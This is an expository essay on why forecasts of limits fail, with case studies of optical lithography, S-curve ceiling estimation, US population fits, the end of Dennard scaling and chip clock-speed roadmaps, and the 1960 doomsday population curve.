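Chipmakers print circuits by optical lithography, in which a lens focuses light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest feature they can print is

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k depends mainly on the coating and the mask. A typical machine of about 1980 used light of 436 nanometres, with an NA of 0.28 and a k of about 0.8, so it could print features of about 1,250 nanometres. Many engineers expected the technique to stop near 1,000 nanometres, and companies invested in X-ray and electron-beam machines to replace it. Chipmakers were printing smaller features with light by the early 1990s. Later forecasts named smaller sizes, and those failed too. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1995), the economist Rebecca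 Henderson attributed the technique's long life to unexpected changes in lenses, coatings and what customers needed.

The formula is a law of optics, but forecasters took the numbers they put into it from current practice. For a single exposure of evenly spaced lines, k cannot physically fall below 0.25. At that value, the 1980 machine could have printed 390-nanometre lines with the same lens and light.

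In air, numerical aperture (NA) cannot exceed 1, because it equals the refractive index of the material between the lens and the chip, which is about 1 for air, multiplied by the sine of an angle. With the 193-nanometre light that chipmakers later adopted, this puts the smallest feature at 0.25 × 193 = 48 nanometres. Engineers then filled the gap with water, which has a refractive index of 1.44 at that wavelength, and raised NA to 1.35. This lowered the limit to 36 nanometres. They went below that by printing one layer in several exposures, each filling the gaps left by the one before. In about 2019 they began mass production with 13.5-nanometre light. The bound on NA in air still holds, but a forecaster who treated it as the end of optical lithography would have been wrong.

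### How much to discount a new alarm

These failures support giving little weight to anyone who announces a limit. Oeppen and Vaupel argue this about life expectancy, where the experts "have repeatedly been proven wrong", and Deming argues it about resources. A forecaster who had ignored every ceiling on life expectancy published between 1928 and 1990 would have been right each time.

But this record leaves out many of the limits that held. Oeppen and Vaupel's average of five years covers only ceilings that people had passed, and they mention that some recent ones had not yet been passed. The average leaves out a ceiling for as long as it holds, whether that is fifty years or forever. People also have more reason to write about a broken limit than about one that holds, so lists of limits rarely include the threshold voltage that helped stop chip clock speeds from rising. Sorting the claims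 by the basis for each one gives a more useful record.

| Claimed limit | Date | Basis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy of 64.75 years | 1928 | Death rates thought achievable | New Zealand women had passed it in 1921 |
| 35 more years of life at age 50 | 1990 | No control over ageing | Japanese women passed it in 1996 |
| US oil peak by about 1970 | 1956 | Oil recoverable with 1956 methods | Output fell from 1970 to 2008, then passed the old peak in 2018 |
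| World oil peak by about 2000 | 1956 | The same, with much less exploration | Output was still higher in 2018 |
| Minimum cost of solar power | Models of the 2000s and 2010s | Modellers' judgement | Costs fell below it |
| Optical lithography ends near 1,000 nm | About 1980 | Lenses and coatings of the time | Chipmakers passed it by the early 1990s |
| 33.7% efficiency for one junction | 1961 | Physical law | Held, though stacked cells exceed it |
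| NA of 1 in air | Long known | Definition and physical law | Held, though lenses in water exceed it |
| Child death rate of zero | Always true | Definition | Held, and gains in life expectancy have slowed |

All the limits in the table that failed came from current practice, and all those that came from a law or a definition held. The table is a small, deliberately chosen sample, so it cannot give the odds for a new claim, but it shows why a single failure rate would mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 announced limits describe current practice and 72 of them fail, while 20 follow from a law or a definition and 2 fail because someone misapplied the law. The overall failure rate is 74%, but the rate is 90% for the first group and 10% for the second. Anyone using the overall rate would trust limits based on current practice too much and limits based on a law or a definition far too little.

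A careful reader could have classified Dublin's and Hubbert's limits as soft without hindsight, because both stated the conditions on their estimates at the time. The lithography limit was harder to classify, because engineers could cite the laws of optics for it even though it depended on their lenses and coatings. A forecaster can guard against this mistake by asking which numbers in the calculation would change if the equipment did.

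A soft limit still deserves some weight, depending on how long people would need to move it. If a forecast ends before they could do so, a soft limit can matter as much as a hard one. Hubbert judged that no improvement in recovery within the next 10 or 15 years would significantly change the date of the American peak, and he was right. The methods that eventually reversed the decline took half a century to arrive.

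## Estimating a ceiling from past data

When neither a law nor a definition sets a limit, a forecaster may try to estimate one from the trend. Forecasters usually fit an S-curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, then slows and levels off, and treat the level it approaches as the ceiling. This works for trends that have already slowed. For a young trend, the fit still gives an estimate of the ceiling, but the data barely constrain it.

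### The logistic equation

The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, comes from the equation

y′ = k(1 − y/L)y

where y is the present size of the quantity, y′ is the amount it gains per year, L is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate it would have if there were no ceiling. Without the bracket, the equation is y′ = ky, which is plain exponential growth. The bracket slows growth as y uses up the ceiling. In a pond that can hold 1,000 fish, with k at 10%, a stock of 10 fish grows by 9.9% a year, a stock of 500 by 5%, and a stock of 1,000 not at all. The pond gains the most fish per year at 500, half the ceiling. This is the turning point, after which the yearly gains shrink.

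The solution of the equation is

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date of the turning point. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the curve is almost exactly Le^(−kt₀) × e^(kt). This is an exponential with growth rate k and starting value Le^(−kt₀). Early data reveal the growth rate and the starting value, but the starting value combines the ceiling with the date of the turning point. A ceiling ten times higher, with a turning point ln(10)/k years later, gives the same early curve.

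The table shows two logistic curves that both start at 1 with k at 10% a year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 0.6% |
| 30 | 19.7 | 20.0 | 1.7% |
| 40 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 129 | 146 | 13% |
| 60 | 288 | 388 | 35% |
| 80 | 749 | 2,297 | 207% |

After 40 years, both quantities have grown more than fiftyfold but differ by less than 5%. The yearly noise in solar module prices is three times as large. The forecaster must also estimate k from the same data, and a slightly lower k would bring the higher curve even closer to the lower one.

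### The damping function

The bracket 1 − y/L is only one way for growth to slow. The general form is y′ = k × f(y/L) × y, where the damping function f starts at 1 when y is small and falls to 0 at the ceiling. If a trend has never passed 100, its data don't show how f behaves when y is above 100. Even noise-free measurements therefore fit many curves that match up to the latest value and then diverge, some of which stop growing the next year while others never stop. If the forecaster assumes that the curve is logistic, three exact, evenly spaced points determine its ceiling, but that result depends on the assumption.

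Suppose growth in the pond falls from 10% a year when it is almost empty to 9% at 100 fish, and the damping function is 1 − (y/L)^β. If β is 1, the curve is logistic and the ceiling is 1,000 fish. If β is 2, the ceiling is 316, and if β is 0.5, it is 10,000. At 50 fish, growth would be 9.5%, 9.75% and 9.3% respectively, and fish counts are not accurate enough to distinguish these rates.

More data do not correct a wrong damping function. *A cautionary tale of model misspecification and identifiability* (2025) fitted logistic curves to simulated populations whose growth slowed in a different way. As the number of observations rose, the estimated growth rate converged to a wrong value, with a 95% interval narrower than 1% of the estimate. A method that did not assume a shape for the damping function gave wider intervals that contained the true value.

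### Why the turning point seems close

The logistic equation gives the ceiling as L = y / (1 − g/k), where g is the current growth rate. Suppose k is 10% and the quantity is at 5% of its ceiling, so it grows by 9.5% a year. The table shows the ceiling a forecaster would estimate from different measurements of that rate.

| Measured growth | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present value | Years to the turning point |
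|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | No ceiling | Never |
| 9.5% (true rate) | 20 | 29 |
| 9% | 10 | 22 |
| 8% | 5 | 14 |
| 5% | 2 | 0 |

A few years of slow growth are enough to put the estimated ceiling at a small multiple of the current value, whatever that value is. A forecaster who repeats the calculation a decade later, after another slow spell, will again estimate that the turning point is close, even though the trend has grown a great deal in between.

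Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, measured the bias in ceilings estimated from early data by simulating S-curves with known ceilings, adding noise and fitting curves to the early part, 10,000 times for each stage. When the data covered only the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate of the ceiling was 0.4 times the true one, and half of the estimates lay between 0.2 and 0.55. The median fit put the turning point seven years away, when it was actually ten. The bias lasted until the data covered 30–40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were nearly unbiased throughout.

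Forecasters can determine the growth rate from early data, but not the ceiling. Once growth levels off, they can read the ceiling directly from the plateau, but they can infer little from it about early growth unless they know the damping function.

Wagenvoort also devised a correction that brought the median estimate back to about the true ceiling. It requires the forecaster to know what kind of noise the data contain, and it works less well when the noise level is high. The noise level in the solar capacity data was about five times that in the main simulations.

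The ceiling of an epidemic is also hard to estimate from early data. Castro, Ares and colleagues concluded in *Predictability* (2020) that nobody can calculate the date when infections will peak with certainty until it arrives. Many people fitted S-curves to the first COVID-19 counts. *Forecasting* (2020) shows the American total from March to July 2020 as two logistic steps, so anyone who took the top of the first step for the ceiling was wrong within months.

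METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, tracks the length of task, in human working time, that AI systems complete half the time in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It fits an exponential rather than a logistic curve because small differences in early data can give logistic curves "wildly different asymptotes". In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released from February 2019 to November 2025. They estimated the turning point as 6 June 2025, five months before the data ended. They fitted the task lengths rather than their logarithms, so the last few models, which had by far the longest tasks, largely determined the curve.

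Ge and colleagues offered this as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not a firm forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* reports that the next model departed from the curve. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which is about seven times the length measured for GPT-5 nine months earlier.

### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

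In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed fitted a logistic curve to the American census counts from 1790 to 1910. Its ceiling was 197.27 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) compared the curve with three later censuses, then fitted a new curve to data that included them. The table gives both curves in millions, next to the counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

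| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 | Census |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1970 | 167.9 | 160.4 | 203.2 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| Ceiling | 197.3 | 184.0 | |

The first curve was within 2% of the next two censuses, which is impressive for a formula with three constants. But on that curve the population would not come within a million of the ceiling until about 2080, and the actual population passed the ceiling in the late 1960s. The curve's turning point is 1914, four years after the last census in the data.

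After the 1930s, when growth was slow, Pearl and colleagues lowered the ceiling to 184 million. They did not know whether the slowdown was a fluctuation or a new trend, and promised to judge between the old and new curves after the 1950 census. The census count was closer to the older curve. Texas A&M University's fit to the data up to 2000 gives a ceiling of 442.5 million, with a turning point in the 1970s.

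Pearl and Reed always said that the curve would hold only if the conditions of growth did not change seriously. That condition helps defend the theory more than it helps a forecaster, who cannot know in advance whether it will be met. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* attributes the later excess to the United States being open to immigration. Birth rates also rose sharply after 1945. Neither change was visible in the counts up to 1910.

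Pearl's later curve for the whole world, which is closed to immigration, did no better. According to Time's *Flattened Population*, it levelled off at 2.6 billion people about 160 years after the forecast. World population passed that figure in the early 1950s.

### Ceilings from outside the series

*Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (Meade and Islam, 2001) reviewed research on how new products spread and concluded that forecasts with a fixed ceiling, estimated from the data, are hard to beat. It also found that simple models tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that no single model is best for every product.

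But their conclusion is about the choice between models. Rival models let the ceiling move with incomes or prices, which the forecaster then has to forecast too. A model with a fixed ceiling can forecast better than these even if its ceiling is far from the true one, as it can be when the data cover only the start of the curve. A fixed ceiling is most useful later in the curve. Christodoulos et al. (2011) forecast broadband subscriptions in two large regions that had already passed the turning point, and held back up to 30 months of data as a test. An estimated ceiling, combined with a trend that flattened towards it, gave better forecasts than two standard S-curves.

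For a young trend, the ceiling has to come from knowledge outside the series. Once L is known, the logistic equation becomes a straight line:

ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t₀)

If the ceiling is known, ordinary regression can estimate the other two parameters, k and t₀. In the first curve of the earlier table, y is 19.7 in year 30. With a known ceiling of 1,000, the turning point falls in year 69, and an error of half a percentage point in k moves it by only two years. Even a rough ceiling helps, since using twice the true value delays the estimated turning point by only ln(2)/k, or about seven years. For this reason, Hubbert's date for the American oil peak was not very sensitive to his estimate of total recoverable oil, which came mainly from geology.

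The outside knowledge can be a physical law, a definition or a count. A forecaster who knows how quickly a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it does not need to guess the size of the epidemic from the first weeks of cases. For trends that nobody understands, Astral Codex Ten recommends the crude rule of expecting them to last about as long again as they already have. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 22% chance of breaking within two years. It is meant for complete ignorance, so a forecaster who knows of a hard bound should not use it.

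The history of similar trends can also help. Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, collected data on 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their S-curves had much the same shape. Forecasts that used this shape were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made decades ahead, with the technology at only 5% of its final level. This is the best evidence that early data can be useful, but the forecasts also depend on data from the 120 other series.

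The database includes only technologies that completed an S-curve, so the method's accuracy may not carry over to technologies that stall or that rivals replace early. The method also gives a wide range for solar power, with a 90% probability that it will supply between 18 and 290 petawatt-hours a year by 2050. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, advises treating S-curves as regularities in past data, not as causes, and warns that fits for young technologies are especially likely to be overconfident.

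### The path of approach

Knowing a quantity's ceiling is not enough to predict how it will approach that ceiling. Suppose 10% of households own a product, the share is growing by 10% a year, and it will eventually reach 100%. The time it takes to reach 90% still depends on β, the exponent in the damping function.

| How growth slows | Years until the share reaches 90% |
|---|---|
| Not at all before 90% | 22 |
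| Late (β = 2) | 30 |
| Logistic (β = 1) | 40 |
| Early (β = 2/3) | 46 |

Wagenvoort found that a β of about 2/3 fitted past technologies best, so growth usually starts to slow earlier than in a logistic curve. The formula for the years until a bound assumes an unchanged pace, as in the first row, and gives less than half the time that a β of 2/3 does.

L can also be lower than the hard bound. American schooling stopped far short of its bound, and some households will never want the product. If the share in the example stopped at 60%, the logistic turning point would come at 30% instead of 50%, about six years sooner.

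## Chip clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor works in step with an electrical clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. Intel's 386 chip of 1985 ran at 16 million ticks per second (16 megahertz), and its fastest Pentium 4 of late 2004 ran at 3.8 billion (3.8 gigahertz, or GHz). Clock speed grew about 33% a year over those 19 years. In 2024 Intel's fastest desktop chip could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, up about 2.5% a year since 2004.

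The driver here was the fall in the voltage that powers a chip. For about a decade, chipmakers lowered this voltage almost every time they made transistors smaller, which limited the heat from faster and more crowded chips. In the early 2000s the voltage came close to its lower limit and almost stopped falling, though transistors continued to shrink. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the number of transistors on a chip could not have kept doubling for decades without falling voltages. That is true of the decades before 2004. The doubling continued afterwards, but clock speeds had to stop rising to allow this.

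### Dennard's rule

A transistor is a switch. A voltage on its gate, which a thin insulating layer separates from the silicon below, turns a current on or off. Each switch moves a small amount of charge, so a transistor uses power at the rate

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second.

Robert Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues at IBM (1974) worked out what happens to this power when a transistor shrinks. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, they divided every dimension and the voltage by the same factor S, so that the electric fields inside the transistor stayed the same. The effect on power follows in four steps.

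1. Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator. The area falls by S² and the thickness by S, so C falls by S.
2. The current also falls by S. The time needed to move the charge is CV/I, which changes by (1/S × 1/S) / (1/S) = 1/S, so the transistor can switch S times as fast.
3. Power per transistor changes by 1/S × 1/S² × S = 1/S².
4. S² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per square millimetre does not change.

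The team tested the rule by making transistors with insulators one-fifth the usual thickness. After rescaling, the current curves of these transistors matched those of the larger ones. The team concluded that even with many more circuits on a chip, "the cooling problem is essentially unchanged".

Each step to smaller transistors, called a generation, took two to three years and had an S of about 1.4, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area. The table shows what one generation does if the clock speed rises by a factor of S, first with the voltage falling as Dennard described and then with the voltage fixed.

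| Change over one generation (S = 1.4) | Voltage falls by S | Voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.71 | × 0.71 |
| Voltage | × 0.71 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.51 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 1.96 | × 1.96 |
| Power per square millimetre | × 1 | × 1.96 |

With the voltage fixed, power density (the heat given off per square millimetre) rises by S², so it doubles about every generation. Even at a constant clock speed it rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation, because the number of transistors per square millimetre grows faster than the capacitance of each one falls. To keep the heat constant, designers must slow the clock, leave parts of the chip idle or find other ways to switch less charge.

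Chipmakers never followed Dennard's scaling rule exactly. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues show in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while feature sizes shrank from 2 micrometres to 0.5. Voltage then fell roughly in line with feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre, until features reached about 0.13 micrometres. Meanwhile, clock speeds doubled each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4, and power density rose thirtyfold in about two decades.

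The extra factor of 1.4 in clock speed came from doing less work per tick. Designers split each instruction into more, shorter stages, so a signal passed through fewer logic gates between ticks. Stages cannot shrink indefinitely, because storing the result of each one takes time. The growth in clock speed therefore had two sources of about equal size, and both were running out.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

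A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Switching speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold. Lowering only the supply voltage slows the chip, so chipmakers have to lower the threshold too.

A transistor below its threshold still leaks a little current, because a few electrons have enough thermal energy to get through. In the best case this leakage is proportional to e^(−qV/kT), where V is the threshold voltage, q is the charge of an electron, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts, so leakage rises tenfold for every 26 × ln(10) = 60 millivolts taken off the threshold. In real transistors, a tenfold change in leakage takes a larger change in threshold. Borkar (1999), in *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, used 80 millivolts at 30°C and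 100 millivolts at 100°C, which is closer to the temperature of a working chip.

Leakage hardly mattered in 1974, when a typical threshold voltage was 2 volts. Dividing that by five left 0.4 volts, still enough to keep leakage low in most circuits. By the late 1990s thresholds were about 0.45 volts and falling by 15% a generation. Borkar, who ran Intel's circuit research laboratory, calculated that leakage power would rise about fivefold each generation, while switching power would stay constant under Dennard's rule.

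This kind of growth gives little warning. Suppose leakage starts at 0.1% of switching power and grows fivefold each generation. After two generations it is 2.5%, which a designer can ignore, and after four it is 62%. Even a tenfold error in the starting value shifts the date when leakage becomes a problem by only about 1.4 generations.

By about 2005, lowering the threshold voltage further would have wasted more power in leakage than the lower supply voltage saved. Horowitz and colleagues put the best balance at leakage of about 30% of switching power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) found in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* that high-performance chips had reached this point at a supply voltage of 1 to 1.2 volts. Reducing both voltages in the next generation would have raised total power for the same performance.

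The bound is therefore only partly hard. The 60-millivolt figure follows from the physics of heat and applies to any conventional transistor at room temperature. The floor of about one volt also depends on how much leakage a chip's owner will accept and how cold the chip runs. At the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the 60 millivolts would fall to about 15. The 1974 paper had considered cooling, and Dennard, Cai and Kumar later discussed it as a way to continue scaling, but few customers want a computer that needs refrigeration.

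Gate-oxide tunnelling is a separate leak. The gate's insulator also got thinner with each generation, and by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick, so electrons could tunnel through it. This limit depended on the material, because other insulators can store the same charge in a thicker layer, which blocks the electrons. In 2007 Intel began selling chips that used such insulators. They reduced the tunnelling but did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

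### The forecasts

Dennard's team warned about the threshold when they introduced the scaling rule in 1974, writing that at room temperature "the subthreshold behavior does not scale as desired". They were mainly concerned about memory chips, which lose their data if transistors leak, and gave no date or voltage at which scaling would have to end.

In *CMOS scaling for high performance and low power* (1995), Davari, Dennard and Shahidi gave a guide for the next ten years that stressed the choice of supply voltage. They included a section on why the threshold voltage could not scale, and judged that both leakage and tunnelling would remain manageable until 2004.

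Warnings grew stronger towards the end of the decade. *MOS Scaling (1998)*, an article in Intel's technical journal, said that the trends of the previous ten years would be extremely difficult or impossible to maintain without new methods. A year later Borkar extended the trends in clock speed, chip size and voltage, and calculated that a chip using 100 watts in 1999 would need about 2,000 by 2010, or about 10,000 if the voltage stayed fixed. Borkar recommended smaller chips, which would use 100 to 200 watts, and continued reductions in voltage, but did not forecast that clock speeds would stop rising.

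Most of the industry's attention went to the tunnelling problem. Chipmakers published a joint plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which set targets for the next 15 years and marked in red those nobody knew how to meet. In the 1999 edition, the red targets formed a "red brick wall" that could block progress by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought that date forward to as early as 2003. Discussion of the wall focused on the gate insulator, a problem that new materials later solved.

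The break reached the market in 2004. In May, Intel cancelled its next single-core processors, code-named Tejas and Jayhawk, and turned to dual-core chips, which have two processors on one chip. In October, it cancelled a planned 4 GHz Pentium 4.

The roadmap did not change at first. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected on-chip clock speeds of 5.2 GHz in 2005, 20 GHz in 2012 and 73 GHz in 2020. It dropped one of the two sources of growth by assuming that designers would stop reducing the work done per clock cycle, because a clock pulse needs a minimum amount of time. But it still let clock speed rise with transistor speed, at about 17% a year in the long run and faster at first, without any reduction for heat.

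Another chapter of the same edition, ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), contradicted the table. In it, the design group calculated that chips built with existing techniques would exceed the power limits of their packaging nearly fourfold by 2020. The group also listed the reasons the old growth in clock speeds would end, but it cited the heat limit there only as an argument against splitting instructions into very short stages.

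Two years later, ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut its forecast for clock speed growth to 8% a year, to reflect the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. It kept its forecast of 17% a year for transistor speed. Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* reproduces a comparison of the editions showing that the 2007–2011 projections were also too high and that the 2012 edition cut forecast growth to 4.3%.

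| Source | Growth per year | Clock speed in 2012 | Clock speed in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 roadmap | 17%, faster at first | 20.1 GHz | 73.1 GHz |
| 2007 roadmap | 8% | 6.8 GHz | 12.4 GHz |
| 2013 roadmap | about 4% | | 5.3 GHz |
| Intel's fastest desktop chips | about 2.5% since 2004 | 4.0 GHz | 5.3 GHz in bursts |

The 2013 edition also forecast 6.2 GHz for 2024, the speed Intel's chip reached that year. After the forecasters included the power limit, their forecasts were accurate for a decade.

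### Targets or forecasts

Defenders of the early roadmaps usually say that their figures were targets. The editions described them that way, particularly where no solution was known. The roadmap existed to tell equipment and materials suppliers what chipmakers would need, and a cautious target could have discouraged investment and so become self-fulfilling. Andrew Kahng (2002), one of the contributors, listed "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the roadmap's tensions. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) also describes the transistor projections as driven by targets for performance and leakage.

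The defence works well for transistors, since an engineer who used the roadmap to plan one was not badly misled. In the comparison Gropp reproduces, the projections before 2006 reflect fairly well what the technology could do, and real processors run at about a tenth of that clock speed to save power.

The argument that the semiconductor roadmap set targets, not forecasts, works less well for clock speeds. The 2005 edition calls its clock speed figures forecasts. Its figure for 2005 was 5.2 GHz, when the fastest desktop chips ran at 3.8 GHz, although the figure refers to local circuits, which can run faster than the rest of a chip. A target for the current year that products have already missed by a quarter is a mistake. When the engineers cut the growth rate in 2007, they did so partly because clock speeds had recently slowed, as a forecaster would.

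Sebastian Nickel asked Dennard and other industry insiders whether the 2007 revisions meant the industry had failed to predict the slowdown or had only set ambitious targets. Dennard would not comment on "wishful thinking vs hard facts", but said, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

History supports Dennard's caution. *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics (1971)* had already identified power as the main limit on one type of circuit. By the 1980s chips of a related type were using more than 10 watts, so chipmakers switched to another type, CMOS, which cut a processor's power roughly tenfold. Engineers who expected a similar solution in 2005 had this precedent. But CMOS already existed when chipmakers needed it, and in 2005 there was no comparable technology to replace it.

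Errors in a target and errors in a forecast also have different consequences. A chipmaker that aims for 20 GHz and reaches only 4 loses some research money, but it may lose its market if it stops trying. Someone who buys software on the assumption that computers will soon be five times as fast needs a forecast of the most likely speed, which the roadmap did not provide.

### More cores and specialised chips

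Lowering a chip's voltage and clock speed together reduces power much more than performance, because power depends on V² × f. Sam Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, used this to explain the move to several cores. In his *High Performance Processors in a Power Limited World*, two cores at 85% of the original voltage and clock speed give about 1.7 times the performance for the same power. That is slightly generous, since the two cores would use 2 × 0.85³ = 1.23 times the original power. At equal power, each core would run at 79% of the original speed and the pair would deliver 1.6 times the performance.

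Dennard, Cai and Kumar projected that over two generations, a slightly lower voltage would let a chip hold four times as many processors, each about 32% faster, without using more power. They assumed that engineers could control the variation between transistors that makes low voltages difficult.

Extra cores can substitute for higher clock speed only when the work can be divided. If 10% of a program has to run in sequence, eight cores make it 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/8) = 4.7 times as fast, 41% less than the ideal eightfold speedup, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. In growth accounting terms, the sequential and parallel parts are complements. Naffziger noted that only a few applications ran in parallel in 2006, and that experts had spent ten years or more on them.

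John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017) puts the growth of single-processor performance at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% from 2003 to 2011, 12% from 2011 to 2015 and 3.5% after that. The growth-accounting rule correctly predicts a slowdown but gets its timing wrong. Clock speeds rose from 16 MHz to 3.2 GHz between 1986 and 2003, which accounts for 31 of the 42 log points of annual performance growth. Subtracting that contribution leaves 11 log points, or about 11% a year. Actual growth was twice that for eight years, then fell to about the predicted rate and later below it.

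The delay came partly because designers could undo some earlier choices. Intel had split instructions into 31 stages in the 2004 Pentium 4 to reach high clock speeds. It went back to 14 in the 2006 Core 2, which did much more work per clock tick. In his slides, Naffziger put the gain in power efficiency at about a factor of two. This kind of gain can happen only once, so a forecaster who extended the 23% would have been wrong again.

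Growth in total computing power slowed much less. In Kogge's data on the ten fastest supercomputers, measured speed kept doubling about every year after 2004, while clock speeds levelled off or fell and the number of cores rose sharply. Over a longer period, growth slowed somewhat. The fastest machine on the TOP500 list performed 124 billion calculations a second in November 1993, 71 trillion in November 2004 and 1.8 billion billion in November 2025, which is growth of 78% a year before the break and 62% a year after it. Part of the growth came from building larger and more expensive machines, so performance per chip rose more slowly.

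Specialised chips made up some of the difference. General-purpose processors use most of their energy fetching and organising instructions, which a circuit wired for one task avoids. In 2005 the roadmap's design group estimated that such circuits could be up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. Graphics processors, which apply one operation to many numbers at once, are less specialised than these circuits but far better suited to parallel work than ordinary processors. They now do most of the computing that trains AI systems.

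### Answers to the four questions

Engineers knew the mechanism behind the bound 30 years ahead, but that alone does not meet the test, which requires naming a driver and giving a value for its limit. Borkar came closest in 1999, with figures for the threshold, the leakage per millivolt and the resulting power in watts, but the article gave no floor for the voltage and recommended lowering it further.

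The forecasters people relied on did not build the power limit into their clock speed forecasts until 2007, three years after Intel had cancelled its chips, and did not do so fully until 2012. The 2005 edition is a clear case of assumption drag. Some contributors calculated the power limit and others filled in the clock table in the same document, but the table did not account for the limit.

The 2005 edition of the ITRS roadmap forecast a clock speed for 2012 that was about five times too high, and it overestimated annual growth by about 17 percentage points. The 2007 edition's forecast for 2012 was about 1.7 times too high. IBM's 2012 mainframe processor ran at only 5.5 GHz, even with expensive cooling. The "red brick wall" forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, because transistors kept shrinking past both 2003 and 2005.

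The date of the break was easier to estimate than the record suggests. According to Kogge's figures, high-performance chips ran at 1.8 volts in 2000. Under Dennard's rule, voltage fell by 30% every two to three years, or about 0.14 in logs per year. With a floor of 1 volt, the formula for the years until a bound gives ln(1.8/1.0) / 0.14 ≈ 4 years, or 2004. With a floor of 0.7 volts, it gives almost 7 years, or 2007. A forecaster in 2000 could not have been sure of the floor, but any plausible value put the break within the decade, whereas the roadmap projected that clock speeds would rise until 2020.

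More cores and specialised chips replaced the driver, and forecasters could have seen both in time. IBM sold a processor with two cores in 2001, and the 2005 roadmap expected the number of cores to double every generation. As a result, almost all of the break carried over to the speed of a single processor, after a delay of several years, but little of it carried over to the total speed of the largest computers. Forecasters needed to distinguish between these two measures.

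## World population and falling fertility

The yearly growth rate of world population peaked in the 1960s, but the total is still rising, much as one measure of computing power broke from its trend early while another continued. Forecasters have misjudged both population measures, sometimes expecting too much growth and sometimes too little. The best-known mistake was published a few years before the growth rate peaked.

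### The curve that reached infinity

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, the denominator approaches zero and N goes to infinity. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke, because it was von Foerster's birthday and the fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

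Von Foerster and colleagues let the growth rate rise with the population, whereas exponential growth keeps it constant, and in their fit it rose almost in proportion. Each time the population doubles, the growth rate roughly doubles too, so the next doubling takes about half as long. In 1960, the model's population was 67 years from becoming infinite. The next doubling would take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and so on, with infinitely many doublings within the 67 years.

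The logistic curve that Pearl and Reed used assumes that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for fruit flies in a milk bottle, which compete for food. But they argued that because people can communicate and work together, a larger human population would be better at overcoming natural hazards and would grow faster.

Past data seemed to support their forecast. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by 7%. They also calculated that Charlemagne, with the data available in his day, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The table compares the curve with later counts.

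| Year | Population on the curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 3.8% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.2 | 42% |

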